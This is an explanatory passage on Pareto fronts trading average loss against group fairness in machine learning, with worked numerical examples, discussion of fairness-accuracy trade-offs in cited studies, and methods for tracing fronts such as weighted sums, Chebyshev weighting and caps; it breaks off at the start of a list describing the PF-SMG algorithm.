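# Pareto fronts between average performance and group fairness

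## Group losses, gaps and the two fronts they define

In machine learning, a Pareto front is the set of best available compromises between conflicting objectives. At any point on it, one objective can improve only if another gets worse. Fairness researchers use Pareto fronts to describe predictive models that serve several groups of people, such as a credit model for men and women or a diagnostic model for rich and poor patients. Such a model can do well on average but badly for one group, and past a certain point, any change that helps that group makes the model worse for another.

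Giving each group its own model would remove much of the conflict, but there are often legal and practical obstacles. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, note that in the United States the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is commonly read as ruling out separate lending models for separate groups, and that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages them in hiring. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, add that a shared model can work without knowing which group a person belongs to. Earlier researchers had also warned that separate models do poorly when data are scarce.

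### Losses, averages and gaps

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. For a yes-or-no prediction the simplest choice is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer; for a prediction of some quantity, a common choice is the square of the error. A group's loss is the average of this number over its members:

group loss = (sum of the losses on the group's members) ÷ (number of members)

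The average loss is the sum of the group losses, each weighted by the group's share of the population. It equals the average loss over all individuals regardless of group, which ordinary training minimises. The gap is the difference between two groups' losses. Its sign shows which group is worse off, and its absolute value is a common measure of unfairness.

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, imagine a hospital whose algorithm correctly diagnoses 90% of "Red" patients and 50% of "Blue" ones. With a loss of 1 per mistake, the group losses are 0.1 and 0.5, and the gap is 0.4. If a fifth of patients are Blue, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. An evaluator who saw only the average would know that the algorithm is right 82% of the time, but not that it misdiagnoses half of Blue patients.

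### Dominated and efficient models

Researchers use dominance to compare models on several objectives at once. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines it for objectives that should be small. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. For example, a model with group losses of 1 and 2 dominates a model with losses of 1 and 3. But neither of the models with losses of 1 and 2 and losses of 0.5 and 4 dominates the other, because each is better for one group.

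A model is efficient if no other model in the class under consideration dominates it. Efficiency therefore depends on the class, since a model can be efficient among linear models even if some neural network has lower loss on every group. It also depends on the list of objectives, and much of the confusion in this field comes from leaving that list unstated.

Chen and colleagues distinguish the Pareto set from the Pareto front. The Pareto set contains the efficient models, each represented by its parameters (the numbers that training sets). The Pareto front contains the values those models achieve on the objectives. Usage varies, however. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026), for instance, uses "Pareto front" for the set of models.

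### A worked example

A model with two parameters, t and y, is enough to show all of this with exact numbers. It serves group A, which is 80% of the population, and group B, which is the other 20%. The group losses are

- group A: t² + y²
- group B: (2 − t)² + y² + 1

Group A does best when t is 0 and group B when t is 2, so no single value of t is best for both. Both do best when y is 0, since any other value adds the same amount to both losses. No setting can remove the extra 1 in group B's loss. Noisier records on group B would have this effect.

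The models that are efficient for the two groups are those with y = 0 and t from 0 to 2, and they form the Pareto set. If y is not 0, setting it to 0 lowers both losses. Raising t to 0 when it is below 0, or lowering it to 2 when it is above 2, also lowers both losses. Between 0 and 2, with y = 0, raising t always raises A's loss and lowers B's. The Pareto front is the corresponding curve of loss pairs, from (0, 5) at t = 0 to (4, 1) at t = 2, with A's loss written first.

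The average loss is 0.8 times the first formula plus 0.2 times the second. Multiplied out, it becomes

average loss = (t − 0.4)² + y² + 0.84

so its lowest value is 0.84, at t = 0.4 and y = 0. There A's loss is 0.16 and B's is 3.56. The gap, B's loss minus A's, simplifies even further, because the squares cancel:

gap = 5 − 4t

The gap between the two groups' losses is zero at t = 1.25. Setting y = 0 as well gives the example's equal-loss point, where both groups' losses, and therefore the average loss, are 1.5625. This is almost twice the minimum average loss.

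### Gradients and descent steps

Training a real model, unlike solving this example by hand, starts from some setting of the parameters and improves it in small steps using the gradient of the loss. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. It is (2t, 2y) for group A and (2t − 4, 2y) for group B. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a descent step for a single loss goes the opposite way. *Federated Multi-Objective Learning with Controlled Pareto Frontiers* (2025) gives the general rule for a step, in which the new parameters are the old parameters plus a step size times a direction.

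At the model t = 1, y = 1, A's loss is 2 and B's is 3. A's gradient is (2, 2), and a step of size 0.1 against it leads to t = 0.8, y = 0.8. A's loss falls to 1.28, but B's rises to 3.08. Lowering y to 0.8 and leaving t at 1 reduces both losses, to 1.64 for A and 2.64 for B. A direction that lowers every objective at once is called a common descent direction.

Once y reaches 0, with t strictly between 0 and 2, no direction lowers both groups' losses. A's loss increases with t while B's decreases, and some weighted average of the two gradients is zero, which is the definition of a Pareto stationary point.

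### The group-loss front and the average-gap front

So far, the objectives have been the two group losses. They define the group-loss front, which Martinez and colleagues study. Martinez and colleagues also observe that discussions of optimality in the fairness literature usually concern the trade-off between error and unfairness. The objectives in that trade-off are the average loss and the size of the gap, which define the average-gap front. In *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning*, Kamani, Forsati and colleagues (2021) build this kind of front from the overall loss and one or more fairness measures. They remark that Martinez and colleagues use other objectives and so are looking for points on a different Pareto frontier.

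If exactly one model minimises the average loss, it lies on both fronts. On the average-gap front, it is the end with the lowest average loss. It is also on the group-loss front, because a model that dominated it there would have a lower loss for at least one group and no higher loss for any other. Since every group's share is positive, that model's average loss would be lower too, which is impossible. Tanji and colleagues state more generally that, under mild conditions, minimising any weighted sum of the group losses yields an efficient model. Ordinary training is the case in which the weights are the groups' shares.

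No argument of this kind works for the gap. As long as B is worse off, raising A's loss shrinks the difference "B's loss minus A's loss", so harm to A counts as an improvement.

In the example, the model at t = 0.3 has a loss of 0.09 for group A and 3.89 for group B. It is Pareto efficient in the group losses, since any change that lowered B's loss would raise A's. Its average loss is 0.85 and its gap is 3.8. The model at t = 0.4 has an average loss of 0.84 and a gap of 3.4, so it dominates the first model on average and gap. Moving from the first model to the second raises A's loss by 0.07 and lowers B's by 0.33. Weighted by the groups' shares, B's decrease slightly outweighs A's increase. The move therefore improves both the average and the gap, even though it makes group A worse off.

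| t (with y = 0) | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss | Gap (B minus A) | On the average-gap front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 | no |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 3.89 | 0.85 | 3.8 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 3.56 | 0.84 | 3.4 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | yes |
| 1.25 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | 0 | yes |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 2.05 | −1 | no |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | −3 | no |

All seven models in the table are efficient for the groups. The average-gap front covers only t from 0.4 to 1.25. Below 0.4, raising t improves both the average and the gap; above 1.25, lowering it does. In between, the average rises as the gap shrinks, along the curve

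average loss = 0.84 + ((3.4 − gap) ÷ 4)²

From these numbers one might guess that the average-gap front always picks out part of the group-loss front. It does not. Change the fixed part of B's loss from 1 to 5 and leave the rest alone. The group-efficient models still run from t = 0 to t = 2, but the gap is now 9 − 4t, and it reaches zero only at t = 2.25. At t = 2 the losses are 4 and 5; at t = 2.25 both are 5.0625. Both groups are worse off at the second model, and it is nevertheless on the average-gap front, because no other model brings the gap to zero at so low an average loss. (Levelling down, in which the better-off group loses and nobody gains, is a close relative of this.)

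Something similar happens with real data. Tanji and colleagues trained logistic regression, a standard yes-or-no classifier, on three samples of American employment records, with men and women as the groups. They added a penalty for treating similar individuals differently and varied its strength. In all three samples the penalised models moved well away from the group-loss front, and Tanji and colleagues call them inefficient. They are inefficient on group losses, but a model that minimises a loss plus a penalty is efficient on that loss and penalty, by the same reasoning that applied to the average loss. Whether the penalised models are wasteful therefore depends on whether the designer meant to minimise the group losses or the loss and the penalty.

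Population shares are also only one choice of weights. Fallah and colleagues give the example of a population that is 90% one group. A weight of 0.9 on that group's loss would be natural, but a designer who wants to protect the smaller group might give each group 0.5. In the worked example, a weight of w on B's loss and 1 − w on A's puts the minimum at t = 2w. B's population share of 0.2 gives t = 0.4, equal weights give t = 1, and a weight of 0.625 gives the equal-loss point. Increasing B's weight narrows the gap only up to 0.625. Beyond that, the gap widens again with A as the worse-off group, so, as Fallah and colleagues warn, a group's weight is not in itself a measure of fairness.

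### Gaps in rates instead of losses

Many fairness measures compare how often each group receives some outcome. Three are common for yes-or-no decisions:

- Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates, meaning that the model says yes to the same proportion of each group.
- Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates. Among people whose correct answer is yes, each group has the same chance of getting one.
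- Equalised odds asks for equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates, the latter being the chance of a yes among people whose correct answer is no.

The last two come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). To draw a front, each condition has to be expressed as a number. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the software library Fairlearn, defines the demographic parity difference as the highest group selection rate minus the lowest. The equalised odds difference is the larger of two gaps, the largest difference between groups in true positive rate and the largest in false positive rate. On a toy set of 18 predictions for three groups, the demographic parity difference is 0.25, but the equalised odds difference is 1.0, the maximum. The second figure comes from three people whose correct answer is no. The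 model accepts both of those in one group and rejects the only one in another.

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, use a front of this type between accuracy, the probability of a correct prediction, and the size of the demographic parity difference between two groups. One classifier dominates another if it is no worse on either objective and strictly better on at least one.

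A gap in selection rates can make the two fronts differ much more than a gap in losses does. Suppose that 60% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B would repay a loan, and that a classifier predicts every case correctly. Both group losses are zero, so no other loss pair is efficient, but the selection rates differ by 0.3. If B is 20% of the population, the way to equalise the rates that adds least to the average loss is to approve a further 30% of group B who would not repay, which adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The average-gap front therefore runs from a loss of 0 with a gap of 0.3 to a loss of 0.06 with no gap, and every point on it except the first is inefficient in terms of group losses. The perfect classifier has no gap under equal opportunity or equalised odds, so there is no conflict under those criteria.

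Rates are also hard to optimise with gradient methods, because a rate jumps when a prediction flips from no to yes. For equal opportunity, Kamani and colleagues replace each group's true positive rate with the group's average loss on people whose correct answer is yes, and penalise the difference between every pair of groups. With c groups, this gives 1 + c(c − 1)/2 objectives including the overall loss, so there are two objectives for two groups and seven for four.

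### Three objectives at once

The economists Liang and colleagues define a front that uses both group losses and the gap. In their definition, one model dominates another if neither group's loss is higher, the gap is no larger, and at least one of the three is strictly smaller. They call the set of undominated loss pairs the fairness-accuracy frontier. It contains every point of the group-loss front, because a dominating model must have a lower loss for at least one group, since equal losses would mean an equal gap. It also contains the losses of every model on the average-gap front, because a dominating model never has a higher average loss or a larger gap, and at least one of the two must be lower.

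Depending on the data, the fairness-accuracy frontier can contain more than the group-loss front. Liang and colleagues call the inputs group-balanced if each group's own best model gives that group a lower loss than the other group. The worked example is group-balanced, since the losses are 0 for A and 5 for B at t = 0, and 4 for A and 1 for B at t = 2. They prove that the frontier and the group-loss front are the same in the balanced case. In the variant with a fixed loss of 5, B has a higher loss than A even under B's own best model. Such inputs are group-skewed, and the frontier then has an extra stretch, here from t = 2 to t = 2.25, along which both groups' losses rise and the gap narrows. Skew can arise when the inputs mean the same thing for both groups but are more accurate for one, as when a hospital keeps better records on its richer patients.

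*Algorithm Design* (2026), the version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, turns this into the rule that lowering accuracy for both groups to gain fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are group-skewed. Here "justified" means only that some designer who values both accuracy and a small gap could prefer the result, not that anyone should.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends the definition to cases where the gap uses a different loss from the one that measures accuracy. For example, accuracy might be measured by each group's error rate, and the gap by the difference in selection rates. The two error rates don't determine that difference, so it becomes a third objective. Each model is then a point in three dimensions, and the frontier can be a surface instead of a curve.

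## What makes the front wide, narrow or a single point

In the worked example, the front runs from the loss pair (0, 5) to the pair (4, 1), so the choice of model can change either group's loss by as much as 4. To see where that 4 comes from, suppose that the model predicts a number and its loss is the squared error. Everyone in group A has an outcome of 0, while outcomes in group B have mean 2 and variance 1. The model's only feature is a random number z, with mean 0 and variance 1, which is independent of outcomes and groups. If the model predicts t + yz, its average squared error is t² + y² for A and (2 − t)² + y² + 1 for B, the same formulas as before.

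So y is the weight on a useless feature, and any value except 0 hurts everyone. The conflict lies entirely in t, which is a single prediction for two groups with different outcomes. More records would not ease it, because the formulas already describe the whole population. (Working from a finite sample adds errors of its own.)

### The best shared prediction

Most models have useful features, and their predictions can differ from person to person. Take a yes-or-no label, and let q_A be the probability of a yes among members of group A with some particular features x. Let p_A be the share of group A that has those features, and define q_B and p_B in the same way for group B. If a designer puts weights w_A and w_B on the two group losses and minimises the weighted sum, Martinez and colleagues prove that the best prediction for people with features x is

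prediction = (w_A p_A q_A + w_B p_B q_B) ÷ (w_A p_A + w_B p_B)

This is a weighted average of the two groups' probabilities. A group counts for more if the designer gives it more weight or if the features x are common in that group.

Martinez and colleagues assume a model that can take any value at each x, so each prediction h can be chosen separately. For squared error, the part of the weighted sum that depends on h is w_A p_A (h − q_A)² + w_B p_B (h − q_B)², and setting its derivative to zero gives the formula. The same formula holds for cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the true label. It also holds for numerical outcomes, with averages in place of probabilities. In the worked example, a weight of w on group B gives a prediction of 0 × (1 − w) + 2 × w = 2w, as in the earlier calculation.

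With this predictor, each group's loss splits into two parts:

group loss = noise + cost of sharing

The noise is what remains when the group has its own ideal model. For squared error it is the average of q(1 − q) over the group's members. The cost of sharing is the average of (h − q)², the squared distance between the shared prediction and the group's own probability. (Martinez and colleagues add up the squared error over all possible labels, which doubles both figures for a yes-or-no label.)

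Suppose a lender's applicants all have identical applications, and 90% of group A and 60% of group B would repay. The noise is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for B.

| Weight on B | Shared prediction | A's cost of sharing | B's cost of sharing | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.0036 | 0.0576 | 0.0936 | 0.2976 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.1125 | 0.2625 |
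| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.0576 | 0.0036 | 0.1476 | 0.2436 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The weights affect only the extra loss from sharing. Each group's loss varies by 0.09 along the front, the square of the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. The 4 in the worked example is likewise the square of the difference between 0 and 2. Halving the difference between the groups would make the front a quarter as wide. Changing the noise would shift the front without changing its width.

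### When the front shrinks to a point

The extra loss from sharing a model is zero for both groups if q_A and q_B are equal wherever the groups have features in common, because the average of two equal numbers is the same whatever the weights. The label then does not depend on the group once the features are known. The extra loss is also zero if the features reveal the group, because only one group is then present at any x and the formula returns that group's own probability. Either way, each group gets the lowest loss any model could give it, and the front is a single point, which Martinez and colleagues call the utopia point.

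Features often predict a person's group imperfectly. Suppose the model in the worked example also has a marker, such as a postcode, that is present for 90% of group B and 10% of group A. With equal weights, the best prediction is 1.8 for people with the marker and 0.2 for people without it. The amount that sharing a model adds to each group's loss falls from 1 to 0.36, and it would be about 0.04 if the marker were right 99% of the time. But the ends of the front do not move. A designer who cared only about group A would still predict 0 for everyone, since some members of A have the marker, and B's loss would still be 5. As the marker improves, the front bends more sharply towards the corner at (0, 1), and it shrinks to that single point only when the marker is perfect.

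Even when the front is a single point, the groups can have unequal losses. Imagine that a lender's records sort applicants into a clear type, of whom 90% repay, and an unclear type, of whom 50% repay. These rates are the same in both groups, so sharing a model costs nothing. But 80% of group A is of the clear type and only 20% of group B. The noise is 0.09 for a clear applicant and 0.25 for an unclear one, which gives

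- group A: 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.122
- group B: 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.218

No choice of weights changes these numbers. The least harmful way to make the losses equal is to predict 0.5 for everybody, which ignores the records and leaves both groups with a loss of 0.25.

If the model also knew each applicant's group, it could make worse predictions for group A alone. A's loss would rise to 0.218 and B's would stay the same, which is levelling down. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that when the features reveal the group, the worse-off group has its lowest possible loss at every point of their fairness-accuracy frontier, so the only way to narrow the gap is to harm the better-off group. Martinez and colleagues point out that the alternative is to find better features.

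### Where the fairest point lies

Noise and the extra loss from sharing a model also determine whether a problem is group-balanced, with each group having the lower loss under its own best model, or group-skewed. Suppose group B is noisier. Under B's best model, B's loss is only its noise, while A's loss is A's noise plus the extra loss from using B's model. B therefore has the lower loss only if A's extra loss is larger than B's extra noise. Fallah and colleagues derive this condition for linear regression and conclude that two equally noisy groups always give a balanced problem.

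In the worked example, B's extra noise is 1 and A's extra loss under B's best model is 4, so the problem is balanced. If B's extra noise is c, the two losses are equal at t = 1 + c/4. The point with the smallest gap is in the middle of the front when c is 0, moves towards B's end as c grows, and reaches that end when c is 4. When c is above 4, the problem is skewed and the equal-loss point is no longer efficient for the groups.

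Liang and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for classifiers in general if the designer may use any rule, including a randomised one. In a balanced problem, the fairest point is on the group-loss front, between the points best for each group. In a skewed problem, it is at or beyond the point best for the worse-off group. The lender whose applicants look the same on paper has a skewed problem, because B's extra noise of 0.15 is larger than the 0.09 that B's best model would add to A's loss.

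Balance tends to arise when the same feature means different things in different groups. In an example from Liang and colleagues, frequent changes of address may be a good sign among high-earning borrowers, because they move for better jobs, but a bad sign among low-earning ones, because they move after evictions. A rule that suits one group will misjudge the other. Their example of skew is a yes-or-no score that matches the true label for three-quarters of one group and two-thirds of the other. Following the score is the best rule for both groups, but it produces more errors in the second.

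They also looked for skew in two sets of health records. The first covered 48,784 Black and White patients, and the task was to predict who would have more than six active chronic illnesses in the following year. The classifier fitted to White patients misclassified 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of White patients. The one fitted to Black patients misclassified 4.2% and 1.9%. Both had a higher error rate for Black patients, so the data are skewed. But much of this gap may arise because severe illness is more common among Black patients, since a rule that predicts it for nobody is wrong for roughly 6% of Black patients and 2% of White patients.

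The second set had 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, and the task was to predict who would return to hospital. The groups were women and men, and Liang and colleagues found almost no trade-off. Prediction was much harder than in the first set but equally hard for both groups, with an error rate of about 39% for each, whichever group the classifier was fitted to.

### Width as a measure of group difference

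If disagreement between groups widens the front, the front's width might show how much two groups disagree. Liu and Vicente (2021) interpret the width this way in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization*. They split each of four standard classification datasets in two by a yes-or-no feature, fitted logistic regression with each group's loss as a separate objective, and approximated the front. They reported each group's accuracy at five representative points on the front and, for comparison, trained an ordinary model on each whole dataset.

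| Dataset | Group sizes | Accuracy gap of the ordinary model | Larger group's accuracy along the front | Smaller group's accuracy along the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart | 183 and 87 | 12.8 points | 79.2–83.6% | 85.1–94.3% |
| australian | 468 and 222 | 3.3 points | 84.8–86.8% | 89.6–91.9% |
| svmguide3 | 1,182 and 61 | 56.4 points | 32.9–80.6% | 29.5–85.2% |
| german.numer | 630 and 370 | 6.4 points | 73.8–77.1% | 77.8–80.6% |

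The fronts for heart and svmguide3 were wider than the other two, and Liu and Vicente conclude that the groups in those datasets are more distinct. The ordinary model also had its largest gaps on these two datasets.

The decomposition supports part of this reading, since a wide front does mean that the groups' best models differ. But those are only the best models in the class considered, which here contained only linear classifiers. A linear classifier that knows a borrower's income group can raise or lower the scores of everyone in that group, but it can't count address changes in a borrower's favor in one group and against them in the other. A more flexible model could, and its front might be much narrower. The smaller group in svmguide3 also has only 61 records, and the accuracies come from the data that Liu and Vicente used for training.

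They also suggest using the range of a front to evaluate bias. This is harder to defend, because the front's width contains no information about noise. The lender with clear and unclear applicants has a front of zero width, yet B's loss is almost twice A's. The width can also exaggerate the conflict. In the example with the postcode marker, most of the front moved close to the corner, but the ends did not move.

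### Whether the trade-off is real

All of this assumes that the data are accurate, but some researchers think that the trade-off is often a product of bad data. Martinez and colleagues limit their analysis to labels that discrimination has not affected. Suppose that the true outcomes for group B in the worked example average 0, as A's do, and that biased records overstate them by 2. The true losses (with y = 0) are then t² for A and t² + 1 for B, so t = 0 is best for everyone. The recorded data still produce a front that is 4 wide, and ordinary training on them gives t = 0.4, which is worse for both groups than t = 0. Bias can also hide a conflict. If B's true outcomes average 2 and the records put them at 0, the front for the recorded data is a single point.

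Missing labels can also distort the measured front. A lender, for example, learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy figures from such records may be wrong for the whole population, and so may any judgement about whether a fairer model of similar accuracy exists.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, accept the labels and blame the features. They suppose that the features, such as test scores, are a noisier record of true ability for a disadvantaged group, so that its qualified and unqualified members are harder to tell apart. They prove that if one group is harder to sort than the other, then changing the most accurate classifiers to give equal true positive rates must reduce accuracy for at least one group. (Their measure of accuracy is an approximation known as the Chernoff exponent,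 which is larger when errors are rarer.)

In an invented example, each group has equal numbers of qualified and unqualified members, and the scores of each follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. In the advantaged group, the unqualified average 0 and the qualified average 3. The most accurate cut-off is 1.5, which rejects 6.7% of the qualified. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 0 and 2, and the most accurate cut-off is 1, which rejects 15.9% of the qualified. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 0.5 reduces that rate to match the advantaged group's 6.7%, but the classifier then accepts 30.9% of the disadvantaged group's unqualified members, and the group's total error rate rises from 15.9% to 18.8%.

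If the unqualified members of the disadvantaged group had averaged −1 in better records, a cut-off of 0.5 would have been the most accurate. Dutta and colleagues prove that there is always some ideal data for which the fair classifier is also the most accurate, and they argue that designers should measure accuracy on such data. But showing that a particular dataset is biased takes outside knowledge of how its records came about, because ideal data exist for any dataset, biased or not.

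A more practical objection is that the trade-off may be too small to matter. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied problems in which an agency must decide who gets limited resources. They found negligible trade-offs across several policy areas, and the result held for different budgets, periods and relative group sizes. Their work extended an earlier finding from a programme in Los Angeles that used social services to keep people out of jail.

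This is good evidence about decisions of that kind, but groups can be in real conflict even when overall accuracy falls only slightly. In the worked example, moving from t = 0.4 to t = 0.5 cuts the gap from 3.4 to 3.0 and raises the average loss only from 0.84 to 0.85. A's loss rises by more than half, from 0.16 to 0.25, but B's loss falls at the same time, so the move appears to sacrifice very little on the average-gap front.

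*To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest evidence that some trade-offs are real. It compares the best shared model with separate models for each group, judging both by the group that does worst. Under one of its loss measures, the loss from sharing is the average of (h − q)². For the lender whose applicants look the same on paper, the best shared prediction is 0.75, and separate models would reduce each group's loss by 0.0225. The paper proves that a shared model must do noticeably worse than separate ones when the groups' probabilities differ and their features look alike. The comparison assumes full knowledge of the population and no limit on the form of the model, so neither more records nor a more flexible shared model can remove this loss.

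Their proof holds the features fixed, though, and adding features can remove the trade-off. Dutta and colleagues derive a condition under which collecting more features makes a group easier to classify. Suppose the lender learns who has a stable job, and that in both groups 95% of people with one repay and 45% of people without one do. If 90% of group A and 30% of group B have stable jobs, this gives the original repayment rates of 90% and 60%. Among people with the same job status, repayment no longer depends on group, so the front shrinks to a point, with a loss of 0.0675 for A and 0.1875 for B. Each group's loss is lower than any model could achieve without the new feature, but the gap between them is 0.12, twice the gap under B's best model without it.

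## How the front is traced

In the worked example, a little algebra gives the whole front. With real models, a designer has to produce efficient models one at a time until their losses outline the front. Ordinary training minimises a single number and produces a single model, so most methods turn the objectives into one number and vary how they do this to get different models.

### Weighted sums

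The simplest method is to train a model to minimise a weighted sum of the losses, with fixed weights, and then repeat the training with other weights. *ParetoChat* (2026) traces this method to Lotfi Zadeh in 1963. In the worked example, weights of w on group B and 1 − w on group A give t = 2w, so the model passes through every point of the front as w goes from 0 to 1.

Weighted sums can be relied on to find the whole front only if the losses are convex. A loss is convex if, between any two settings of the parameters, it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those settings. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026), a study of the design of physical structures, gives the standard result that if all the losses and the set of allowed parameters are convex, every efficient model minimises some weighted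 sum, though a few may need a weight of zero. Both group losses in the worked example are convex, and so are squared error and cross-entropy for linear models. A neural network's losses usually aren't, so weighted sums may miss part of the front.

Minimizing a weighted sum of group losses can miss efficient models. Suppose the only available models have losses on groups A and B of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). None dominates another, so all three are efficient. With a weight of w on group B and 1 − w on group A, their weighted sums are w, 0.6 and 1 − w. The middle model never has the lowest sum, because either w or 1 − w is always at most 0.5. *ParetoChat* calls a point like this unsupported. It lies in a dent in the front, on the higher-loss side of the straight line between its neighbours. If the whole front bends that way, weighted sums find only its two ends, as *Multicriteria Optimization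 and Decision Making* (2024) points out.

If the designer is free to randomise, the middle model is no longer efficient. Tossing a coin for each person to choose between the outer two models gives both groups an expected loss of 0.5, which is better than the middle model's 0.6. Randomising between two models can reach any point on the line between them, so it fills in every dent in the front. For squared error, averaging the two models' predictions does at least as well as the coin. But both methods require keeping two models running, and the coin can give two people with identical records different decisions. If that is unacceptable, the middle model is still efficient.

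Even when weighted sums can reach the whole front, evenly spaced weights may not give evenly spaced points. Many fairness methods minimise "error + λ × unfairness", where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that this is a weighted sum. In the worked example, minimising the average loss plus λ times the size of the gap gives t = 0.4 + 2λ until λ reaches 0.425, and t = 1.25 from then on. If a designer tries eleven values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the first five give gaps of 3.4, 2.6, 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2. The other six all give the equal-loss point, so more than half of the training runs produce the same model. *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization to Improve Reliability and Cost* (2019) also warns about uneven spacing, but describes weighted sums as a good way to get a rough first picture of the front.

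### Chebyshev weighting

Wei and Niethammer minimise the largest weighted loss instead of the sum. For each objective, they take

weight × (loss − lowest achievable value of that loss)

and train the model to make the larger of these numbers as small as possible. In the three-model example, the lowest achievable loss is 0 for both groups. With equal weights of 1, the largest weighted loss is 1 for each of the outer models and 0.6 for the middle one, so the middle one wins. With weights of 1 − w on A and w on B, it wins whenever w is between 0.375 and 0.625.

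This method, called Chebyshev weighting, can find every efficient model for some choice of weights, whether or not the front is convex. But it can also return models that are not efficient. Suppose a fourth model has losses of (0.6, 0.5). It dominates the model at (0.6, 0.6), but with equal weights the two tie, because the larger loss is 0.6 for both. The usual remedy is a second step that picks the tied model with the lowest total loss. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a two-step version for rules that assign actions to people, such as insurance premiums or training places. They balance the decision maker's reward against equal treatment of the groups and equal results from that treatment. They avoid weighted sums because those can miss efficient rules when the class of rules is not convex.

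The same weights can also select a different model in the Chebyshev method than in a weighted sum. In the worked example, the lowest achievable losses are 0 for A and 1 for B, and the best model under the Chebyshev method satisfies (1 − w)t² = w(2 − t)², where w is the weight on B. A weight of 0.2 gives t = 2/3, whereas the weighted sum gives t = 0.4. Using population shares as Chebyshev weights therefore does not minimise the average loss.

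Wei and Niethammer tested the method on records of criminal defendants and on the Adult Income dataset, a set of American census records widely used in fairness research. The two objectives were cross-entropy and an estimate of how much a person's group affected the network's internal values, measured among people whose records made either group plausible. They rescaled both objectives to a similar range and chose 15 weights, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale because evenly spaced weights tend to produce clumps. They then trained a network for each weight on each of 100 random splits of the data. For one dataset and one version of the fairness objective, this made 1,500 networks, which took about 750 hours of computing at about half an hour each. Finally, they discarded the dominated networks. The theory covers only exact minimisers, which trained networks rarely are, so a designer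 should expect to discard some models even with Chebyshev weighting.

### Caps on the gap

A designer can also cap the gap instead of including it in the objective. They minimise the average loss among models whose gap is at most ε, then repeat this for other values of ε. In the worked example, a cap of ε between 0 and 3.4 gives t = (5 − ε) ÷ 4.

The same idea works for group losses. In the three-model example, minimising A's loss while keeping B's at or below 0.7 selects the middle model. De Weer and colleagues explain that every efficient model is the solution for some cap, whatever the shape of the front. Choosing the caps is difficult. A cap can be too tight for any model to meet, such as a loss below 1 for group B in the worked example, or too loose to have any effect, such as any cap above 3.4 on the gap. Evenly spaced caps also space the models evenly on only one of the objectives.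 For example, cutting the gap from 3.4 to 0 in four equal steps raises the average loss by about 0.05, 0.14, 0.23 and 0.32 in turn.

De Weer and colleagues compared weighted sums and caps with a method by Pascoletti and Serafini. This method starts from a reference point and raises all its values in fixed proportions until some model is at least as good on every objective. In the three-model example, if it starts from (0, 0) and raises both values equally, it stops at (0.6, 0.6). Chebyshev weighting is the special case in which the reference point consists of the lowest achievable losses. On their design problems, weighted sums and caps could leave clusters of points and holes along the front, while the Pascoletti-Serafini method handled dents and breaks in the front well. The breaks arose because different stretches of the front came from different local optima. The study did not include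 neural networks, which also have many local optima.

In *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, Liu and Vicente (2020) compared their algorithm with a baseline that minimises the loss of a logistic regression while capping the covariance between a person's group and the model's score. This covariance is a smooth stand-in for the gap in selection rates. They spaced the caps evenly from zero to the value reached by a model trained only for accuracy. Between 70 and 80% of the resulting models were dominated, and they removed these before comparing the methods.

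This is surprising, because the problem was convex and an exact solver would return almost no dominated models. Small numerical errors are one possible cause. With 1,500 evenly spaced caps in the worked example, the average losses at the two loosest caps differ by less than a millionth. An error of a millionth in the solution for the looser cap would leave that model dominated by its neighbour. The models may also have ranked differently when tested on new data. Either way, a designer who uses closely spaced caps has to check the results for dominated models.

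Caps gave no reasonable trade-offs when Liu and Vicente switched to a non-convex measure of equal opportunity. In theory, caps can trace a front of any shape, but the solver has to find the best model under each cap, and it may fail to do so without convexity.

### Keeping a list of models

Liu and Vicente prefer to improve many models together. Their algorithm, PF-SMG (short for "Pareto front stochastic multi-gradient"), needs neither weights nor caps. It keeps a list of models and repeats three steps:

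1. Add slightly altered copies of every model on the list.
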